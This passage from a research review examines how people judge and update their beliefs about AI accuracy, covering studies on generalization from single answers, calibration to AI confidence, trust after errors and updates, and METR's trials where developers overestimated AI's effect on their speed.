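Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people generalizing, using questions from 79 tasks. MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, supplied 57 of the tasks, and the other 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and other problems meant to be difficult for language models. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, they reported how they expected an unnamed language model to do on one question, before and after seeing how it had done on the other.

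In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs, most people's beliefs didn't change. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth that BERT ranked highest. A final stage supplied 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people, for testing the predictions. Because of this sampling, the full dataset contains far more belief changes than everyday use would produce, so the pilot is a better guide to how often a single answer changes someone's beliefs.

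People's generalizations were predictable enough that BERT could distinguish the pairs that changed beliefs from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula based only on whether the model had answered the first question correctly. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones. Across random pairs, the average predicted probability of a change in belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about color would barely raise people's confidence in the model's chemistry, but a wrong one would probably lower it.

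### Results by cost of error

The researchers then tested eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. All eight are now obsolete, so the results are of historical interest. For 500 random pairs of questions, the researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe about the second question after seeing the model's result on the first. They scored each estimate by how well it matched whether the model got the second question right.

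The researchers varied how heavily wrong answers counted. When right and wrong answers count equally, the score represents a user who relies on a model whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Counting wrong answers 99 times as heavily represents a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on it.

| | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
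| Llama-2 (largest version) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. They also describe how Llama-2 worked out a quantity in an economics problem, which led people to expect it to get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got that question wrong.

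These scores are weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests, because larger models could do better at the 50% threshold just by being right more often. If people gave every answer from every model a 60% chance of being right, a model with 80% accuracy would score 0.56 and one with 40% accuracy would score 0.48, even though nobody had distinguished between the models.

The reversal at the 99% threshold is also very small. Nearly all the weight at that threshold falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model failed. People gave Alpaca's wrong answers roughly a 61% chance of being right, and GPT-4's a point or two more. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. On a second measure, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, GPT-4 again came last at 99% but was still the best of the eight models at 95%. A user who insists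 on 99% certainty also wouldn't rely on a model they think is 61% likely to be right. The argument that a better model can do worse in use is sound, but the evidence that this happened with GPT-4 is weak.

### What the survey left out

The survey named no model, so participants judged whatever they imagined a typical language model to be, and the researchers compared those beliefs with the performance of eight very different systems. The estimated beliefs about Alpaca and GPT-4 could differ only if the two models had got different first questions right. Someone who knew that the answers came from GPT-4 might have started out more confident in the model. A survey can avoid this problem by naming the system, as *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) does. In this online game, players predict how well GPT-4 will do on particular questions.

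Participants saw only one answer before they revised their belief. Vafa and colleagues suggest that, under certain assumptions, one could calculate the effect of several answers from the effects of single ones, but they didn't test this. They modeled people in the aggregate, so the results don't show whether some people generalize much better than others. Participants also didn't choose which questions to give a model, so the researchers inferred those choices from their beliefs.

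Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalize differently as they came to understand language models better, and called for new data over time. No one seems to have published a repeat of the survey. A repeat would need to separate changes in people from changes in models. Asking new participants about the same pairs would show whether people now generalize differently. Giving the same questions to newer models would show whether the old pattern of beliefs fits them better or worse, and this would take little work because the researchers published their data. But models now score close to the maximum on MMLU, so a useful repeat would also need harder questions.

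### Uneven capability and human ideas of difficulty

Generalizing from a few answers works well when judging people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. In a small side experiment, Vafa and colleagues had participants predict answers in chemistry and logic without knowing whether they came from people or AI. Participants' confidence was a better guide to the human answers than to the AI answers. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, a news article about the research, presents this as a general finding, though the experiment involved two tasks and 15 human test-takers. Rambachan's explanation in the article is that language models "don’t actually show patterns of expertise like people would".

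In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) say that newer models are still uneven, or "jagged", and propose publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users can't tell where it is reliable.

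Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, and its errors were unrelated to human difficulty. But for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of getting it right by about 3 points. Participants predicting another person's performance lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points.

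This assumption also affects what people learn from a single result. Suppose a strong student passes an easy problem 99% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while a weak student passes them 80% and 20% of the time. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail the hard one, so failing the easy problem is much stronger evidence of low ability. People applied the same logic to ChatGPT, lowering their estimates of its ability more after it failed an easy problem and raising them more after it solved a hard one. This logic is sound for students, but it misleads people when a system's errors don't depend on how hard humans find the problem.

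Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed current and expectant parents real questions and answers in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but one group saw understandable misunderstandings and the other saw strange ones. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy, and a reply about where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while one about baby food is a strange one. Afterwards, 49% of parents who saw understandable mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so parents who saw the stranger errors were more likely to turn down a good system.

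A later experiment found a weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, so beliefs may have changed without affecting the bids.

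The number of errors mattered slightly more. People bid 27 cents after one error in ten and 21 cents after five. Someone who cared only about average winnings would make these bids if they expected a 54% and a 42% chance of success, though the tool had succeeded 90% and 50% of the time. The bids also reflect people's caution about losing money and doubts about their ability to write a good prompt.

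The two studies differ in how much evidence people had. Dreyfuss and Raux showed a single result on a mathematics problem, so its difficulty was one of the few clues available. Anthis and colleagues showed ten results and then a summary with the percentage of errors, which may have made each task's difficulty seem less important. They suggest that people may accept an AI whose strengths differ from their own if they can clearly see where it fails.

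People also generalize between tasks that have little in common. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. A participant whose belief about the assistant's ability was 10 points higher at the end of one task typically started the next with a belief about 3 points higher.

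Some of that link could reflect optimists giving high figures throughout. But the researchers randomized the order of the tasks and set the assistant's accuracy at 30%, 60% or 90% depending on the task. When they left participants' earlier beliefs out of the analysis, the assistant's accuracy on one task predicted participants' starting belief about the next. Experience with one task therefore seems to have affected expectations for another. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rational judgment, though some carryover would be reasonable for anyone who thinks good systems tend to be good at many things.

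### When people can predict an algorithm

Uneven capability doesn't make every complex system unpredictable. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict what an algorithm will do if it meets three conditions:

- It is *available*, meaning that the idea behind it comes easily to mind.
- It is *compact*, meaning that people can grasp its behavior as a single idea.
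- It is *aligned*, meaning that it applies the idea much as people would.

To test this, the researchers built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media and assigned each of 1,250 people to one of them. Participants studied a feed ranked by their algorithm, practiced with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 85% of the time on average when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met all three and at most 61.6% for the others.

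Computational complexity made little difference. People could predict a ranking by writing quality, as judged by GPT-4o, but not one by the proportion of commas, because few people thought of commas. These results go beyond the 2024 survey, which showed that people's expectations often fail to match a model but not what kind of model they would match.

Some participants predicted well for the wrong reason. One was right 87% of the time by choosing posts with fewer words, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. The shortcut worked because word count happened to be related to that ratio in those posts, so it could fail if the algorithm or the mix of posts changed.

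The study covers one kind of algorithm, which stayed the same throughout a single session. Popowski and colleagues also point out that predicting what a system will do differs from predicting when it will make a mistake, and user calibration depends on predicting mistakes. If their theory extends to mistakes, a chatbot that fails at one recognizable kind of task, such as counting letters, should be easier to judge than an equally accurate one whose failures have no common theme. Anthis and colleagues have proposed a similar test, which would compare errors that follow an obvious pattern with errors that occur at random or depend on an easily missed detail.

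## Experiments in which people learn over many rounds

People who regularly use a chatbot find out whether at least some of its answers were right, but studies that collect one-off judgments of a fixed system don't capture this. To study what people learn from such feedback, researchers ask participants for dozens of judgments in a row, usually telling them after each one whether the system was right. Some researchers also change the system partway through.

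### How far one result should move a belief

Even a perfect reasoner needs many results to learn how accurate a system is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people with an ideal learner who follows this rule:

new belief = (*S* × starting belief + right answers seen) / (*S* + all answers seen)

*S* is the weight of the starting belief, expressed as a number of answers. Someone who starts at 70% with an *S* of 10 treats that belief like a record of seven right answers in ten. One wrong answer lowers it to 7/11, or 64%, and one right answer raises it to 8/11, or 73%. If the system is right only 30% of the time, the belief after ten typical results is 10/20, or 50%, which is still 20 points too high. After 50 results it is 37%.

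The researchers applied this rule to data from Biswas and colleagues' earlier experiment with a simulated assistant. The assistant's accuracy differed between tasks but stayed the same for all ten questions in a task. After each result, participants stated how likely the assistant was to be right in future.

On average, stated beliefs moved about half as far as the rule required, but few participants made such a partial adjustment on any single trial. After a result, 67% of stated beliefs didn't move at all, and the rest moved about 95% as far as required. Biswas and colleagues warn that the 95% figure doesn't prove people reason almost perfectly when they change their minds, because it comes only from the reports that moved. An unchanged report can also hide a small change in belief. For someone at 90% with an *S* of 10, a right answer should add less than one point, which most people would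 round away.

People were more likely to change their stated beliefs when the result was further from what they expected. If beliefs stay the same for a while and then change suddenly, the measured gap between a person's beliefs and the AI's actual performance depends partly on whether the researcher asks just before or just after a surprising result.

### Estimates that drift when the system stays the same

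In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept a system's accuracy at 80% throughout three experiments. Participants reviewed its output in three rounds and estimated its accuracy after each. In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether the system had correctly marked the human faces in 30 images per round. Their estimates were lower after the third round than after the first. In the second, 144 people checked whether the system had correctly identified 15 passages per round as coming from history or computer science textbooks. Their estimates rose from each round to the next. The third experiment, with 94 people, varied the order of the passages, and estimates rose again.

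After the last round of images, participants also rated how much the system had changed. Some had only marked each image as right or wrong, while others had also corrected the errors by adding and deleting boxes around faces. Those who made corrections thought the system had changed more for the worse, perhaps because correcting an error makes it easier to remember. Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. According to the paper's abstract, making corrections also lowered participants' trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy, but neither effect was statistically significant in this experiment.

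The rising estimates in the text experiments are weaker evidence that people saw a change that wasn't there. The researchers asked how likely the system was to classify a passage correctly, which is a question about the system in general. A person who started with a low estimate and raised it as evidence came in would have been learning about a constant system.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an earlier version of the image experiment, in which 153 people saw a system whose accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. According to the 2026 paper, these differences produced no significant findings. People may still have noticed the changes, because the 2020 analysis used the difference between each estimate and the system's accuracy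 in that round. If people's estimates had followed the accuracy up and down, this difference would have been similar in all three groups.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

An AI's stated confidence can help users even when it is badly calibrated, as long as they learn how to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people learn to do this in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of colored dots, then saw which color an AI had picked as more common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told if it was. The colors were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

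The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, and this never changed. Only the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed:

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
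| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People improved in every condition, and their overall estimate of the AI's accuracy also moved closer to the truth. In the standard condition, they judged about 60% of its answers correct in the first ten trials and 54% in the last ten, compared with an actual accuracy of 50%.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into their own estimate, *v*, of the chance that it is right:

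log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The first parameter, *b*, is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate at every level of confidence. The second, *w*, is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value, one with *w* = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative *w* gives lower estimates when the AI is more confident.

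The researchers estimated that people started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. At those values, a person believes that an answer stated with 80% confidence has an 83% chance of being right, and that one stated with 20% confidence has a 41% chance. So people initially accepted high confidence roughly as stated but trusted low-confidence answers too much.

After each trial, the model compares the estimate with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

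change in *b* = learning rate × (outcome − *v*)

change in *w* = another learning rate × (outcome − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Suppose the AI reports 80% confidence and is wrong, so outcome − *v* is −0.83. In the overconfident condition, the learning rate for *b* after a wrong answer was 0.46, which would lower *b* from 0.60 to 0.22. The next time the AI reports 50% confidence, the person would believe it has about a 55% chance of being right, instead of 65%.

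People corrected for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence. By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in these two conditions and the standard one, so people were using the AI's confidence much more.

Li and Steyvers classed anyone who was right on 60% or less of the last 20 trials as a non-learner. This applied to 44% of participants in the reversed condition and less than 15% in the other conditions. In the reversed condition, learners ended with an average *w* of −2.15, so they had learned to treat high confidence as a bad sign. Non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. In the model, learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners after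 the AI made an error. This describes the difference between the groups more than it explains it, because the researchers had grouped people by how well they learned.

The AI's confidence was also far more informative than a real chatbot's. An ideal observer could have correctly judged whether the AI was right on 97% of its answers, and the AI's confidence would have had an AUC above 0.99, compared with the 0.70 to 0.85 typical of language models on realistic factual questions. A real model's confident errors are often due to chance, so people would need many more trials to learn how much to discount its confidence.

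### What five confident mistakes do

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when a system that people have learned to use fails for a short time. Each round of their game had four steps:

1. The participant read a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.
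2. The participant judged whether the AI was right or wrong.
3. The participant bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgment.
4. The game revealed whether the AI was right, and the participant won or lost the bet.

In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time throughout all 60 rounds, and it was more confident when it was right. Another group saw ten rounds like these, then five in which the AI was wrong every time but 70% to 100% confident, and then 45 more like the first ten.

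The control group bet an average of 7 cents and was right about the AI 89% of the time. The group that saw the confident mistakes bet 5 cents and was right 78% of the time. After the mistakes, its winnings grew by 4.0 cents per round, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

The researchers used bets because people can answer a question about trust carelessly at no cost, but a careless bet loses money. They also cite evidence that what people report differs from what they do. Bets are therefore better evidence than ratings that participants mean what they say. However, these bets can't be converted into perceived accuracy. People bet on their own judgment, so a person who was certain that an answer was wrong would bet as much as one who was certain it was right. The size of the bet also depends on people's attitude to risk. Someone whose judgment has a probability *q* of being right expects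 to win

bet × (2*q* − 1)

which is highest at the full 10 cents whenever *q* is above 50%. Anyone who bets 5 cents is being cautious as well as uncertain. The choices between an AI's answer and a wheel with known odds avoid this problem, but they would have made 60 rounds very slow.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Mistakes inserted | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Judgments right up to round 40 | Judgments right after round 40 |
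|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single mistake could have been due to chance. After five mistakes, bets fell clearly and showed no recovery by the end of the game, even though people's judgments got better. In the last 20 rounds, this group was right 90% of the time. They would have earned about 8 cents per round by betting the full 10 cents, but could expect only about 4.2 cents at their average bet of 5.3 cents.

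Some caution made sense at first, because the AI had typically been right in only seven of the first 15 rounds. By round 60, its overall record was about 64%, not far below the control group's 70%, but the gap in bets had not narrowed. However, participants couldn't know that the confident mistakes were over.

A third group saw five answers that were right but had a confidence of only 10% to 40%. This raised the AI's accuracy to 100% for those rounds, but people still bet less than the control group afterward. The effect was smaller than after confident mistakes. People in this game may therefore bet less because they have concluded that the AI's confidence is a poor guide, even if they don't think the AI is less accurate.

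When the researchers mixed mathematics and trivia questions and inserted confident mistakes in only one subject, bets fell in both subjects, by 0.94 cents in the one with the mistakes and by 0.53 cents in the other.

### The timing and severity of a single error

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied the timing and severity of a single AI error. Their 364 participants watched an AI check 14 images, either for possible military threats or for social media content that might harm children. For most participants, the AI flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. A separate group rated some of these errors as severe and others as mild. The AI's accuracy was 13 out of 14 for everyone who saw an error, whenever the error came, and 14 out of 14 for the rest.

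Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust was 2.72 when the last image produced a severe error and 3.35 when it produced a mild one. Clear differences appeared only in the military version. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, the timing and severity of errors each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that severe errors harm trust most when they come last became weaker (p = 0.08).

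The ratings don't show that people misjudged the AI's accuracy, because a person who correctly counted one error in 14 could reasonably trust the AI less if that error might have got someone killed. It is harder to justify trusting the AI less because the error came last, since a late error is no stronger evidence about the AI than the same error made earlier. But each person gave only one rating, so the study can't show whether an early error lowered trust that later recovered or never lowered it much. Some comments suggest that trust recovered. One participant, whose AI got only the first image wrong, went from thinking it a "bad AI tool" to a "surprisingly really good" one.

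People can therefore give different ratings to an AI that averages 13 right in 14, depending on what they saw just before they answered. A survey taken after a well-publicized failure could have the same problem.

### When a more accurate version gives worse results

An update can also change which cases a system gets wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer releases an update that raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make worse decisions than before the update.

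An update is fully *compatible* if it gets everything right that the old version got right. The *compatibility score* measures how close it comes:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the paralegal from the earlier example has an AI that reviews 100 documents. The old version errs on all 20 handwritten documents and on nothing else. She has learned this, so she does those herself and accepts the other 80 answers. The new version reads handwriting perfectly but errs on 15 typed documents that contain tables. Its accuracy is 85%, and its compatibility score is 65/80, or 0.81. The payments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were 4 cents for accepting a right answer, minus 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and nothing for doing the task oneself. With those payments, the update has this effect:

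| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 65 | 85 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Total gain | $3.20 | $0.20 | $3.40 |

The paralegal loses almost everything until she learns where the new errors are. Measuring only her overall belief would not reveal this problem. If she still thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, her signed gap is −5 points, so she appears to underestimate it slightly even though she accepts 15 wrong answers.

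To test this, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which people decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players couldn't learn to judge the objects, but they could learn which ones Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might go from failing on blue squares to failing only on small ones. For others, it introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly.

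The compatible update improved people's scores. People who got the incompatible update scored lower than people whose Marvin had never improved. Their scores dropped right after the update and later stabilized as they learned Marvin's new pattern of errors. Both updates made that pattern equally complex, with three features instead of two, so complexity alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers then checked whether ordinary machine learning produces compatible updates. They trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper also says that the score is 0 when all of an update's errors are new, but its formula gives 0.81 for the paralegal's example, where all 15 errors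 are new. Updates also rarely come with 25 times as much data, and smaller ones may be more compatible.

Developers can train for compatibility by adding an extra penalty for new errors:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + *λ* × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A higher *λ* makes the new version more compatible. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but achieving very high compatibility meant losing more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) looks at fitting the trade-off to individual users, who have learned to trust a system on different cases. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out the more basic difficulty that nobody can calculate the score where the right answers are unknown.

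### Switches that people can't detect

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice when a system changes. Each of the 252 participants did eight searches, using face recognition to find matches for American Civil War portraits. For each search, the program randomly used either a 2017 model or a more accurate one from 2021, so the model could change between searches without warning. After each search except the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search.

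They were right about whether the model had changed 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% of cases where it hadn't. Yet they rated the newer model as more accurate, at 34 compared with 18 for the older one on a scale from −100 to 100. People's ratings can evidently reflect a difference in quality even when they can't tell when the model changed. This is encouraging for user calibration, but the ratings have no units, so we can't check whether they changed enough.

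The better model helped people only a little. They found 63% of the available matches with it and 56% with the older one, and about 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model.

In a second study, ten regular users of a Civil War photo website could switch between an old model and a new one for two weeks, but weren't told how the two differed. They preferred the new one for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They came up with conflicting theories about what had changed. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Users who are told only that a system has changed still have to work out what they should now trust it with.

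### Feedback outside the laboratory

Almost all these experiments gave people the right answer at once, or used tasks where errors were easy to see. Chatbot users may learn of an error months later or never. Suppose the tenant's chatbot gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, but she learns of only ten of those errors and assumes that every other answer was right. She will conclude that the chatbot is right 90% of the time, which is 20 points too high. More experience won't correct her if she keeps learning of only a third of the errors. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or missing, but they didn't test this.

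The sessions were also short. Dhuliawala and colleagues' 60 bets took under seven minutes on average, and Li and Steyvers' 50 trials took about nine. Bets that hadn't recovered after 45 rounds might have recovered by the next morning, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses could weaken both trust and mistrust. Measuring how people learn over months requires surveying the same people repeatedly.

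Real updates are also harder to follow than the changes in these experiments. Developers often release them without an announcement, and a single update can improve a chatbot's performance on some tasks, worsen it on others and change its tone. Marvin changed only once, and its errors followed a rule that players could discover. The 2020 face-detection experiment was the only one that both changed a system's accuracy within a single task and asked people to estimate that accuracy as a percentage. Its participants could see every error.

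## Trials comparing the gains people feel with the gains measured

People who use AI for work often judge it by how much time or effort it saves them, which isn't the same as how often it is right. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and an AI gets it right nine times in ten. For someone who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones by hand:

average time with AI = prompting + checking + (share wrong × time by hand)

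If prompting takes two minutes and checking takes three, the task takes an average of 6 minutes instead of 10, a saving of 40%. If checking takes eight minutes, the average is 11 minutes, which is slower than working without the AI. A person could know the AI's accuracy exactly and still be wrong about the benefit because they misjudge how long checking takes.

It is also hard for people to learn from experience how much time AI saves them. Users sometimes find out that an answer was wrong, but they never see how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate the average saving by randomly assigning AI to some tasks or people and comparing the average times with and without it. They can then subtract this measured saving from the saving people report, as they would when calculating a signed gap.

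### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

The best-known trial of this kind comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large, public software projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years. Each task had four steps:

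1. The developer chose a real piece of work, such as fixing a bug, that should take no more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A random draw decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screen, and reported how long it took.

The developers completed 246 tasks, mostly in early 2025. When they used AI, they usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models then but are now long out of date. At the end of the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time. The researchers also asked 88 experts to predict the result, and paid more for closer predictions.

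| | Effect of AI on working time | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers' final estimate was therefore 39 percentage points too favorable to AI, and doing the tasks had barely changed their minds. They misjudged AI's effect even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it.

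Developers who were allowed to use AI didn't have to, so anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues think overoptimism probably contributed to the slowdown by leading developers to use AI too much. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing it by hand.

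Participants may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. This could explain why they continued to use AI, but not why they thought they were faster.

### What sixteen developers can show

The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The researchers calculated the effect with this regression:

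log(time) = *α* + *β* × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + *δ* × log(forecast time without AI)

The change in time is e^*β* − 1, so a *β* of about 0.17 means 19% more time. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and without the forecasts to correct for this, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%. The researchers also checked the developers' reported times against the screen recordings. For the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% in the recordings and 24% in the reported times.

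A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, argues that the interval is still too narrow for conclusions about developers in general. Another trial with different people and projects could have a different true effect, and one trial can't show how much such effects vary. The reanalysis therefore takes estimates of that variation from medical and economic trials. It estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average, depending on the assumptions. Under one set of assumptions, the plausible effects range from 55% less time to 193% more.

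This is a good reason not to generalize from the slowdown, but it matters less for the finding that these developers misjudged their own speed. Their estimate of a 20% saving was 22 points too high even if the true slowdown was only 2%, and 59 points too high if it was 39%. These figures ignore uncertainty about the developers' average estimate, but that average would have to be much lower for the overestimation to disappear.

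The developers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. They slowed down more on tasks they had more experience with. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers spent on a set task by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. The effect of AI on speed therefore seems to depend on the setting, and people who overestimate the benefit in one setting may judge it accurately in another.

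Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours of experience, and including their tasks lowers the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

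To measure felt gains, researchers also have to ask people who have used the tool. In an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), researchers asked the group without Copilot how much time it would have saved them. That group had seen only a one-minute demonstration video, so their answers were expectations rather than felt gains.

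### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced that they considered the results unreliable and would redesign the experiment (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

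METR (2026) nevertheless published the estimates. A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new confidence intervals in METR's update include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten developers, and METR warns against relying on it.

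The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to persuade people to work without AI.

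A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer holds back those four, the trial will measure only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

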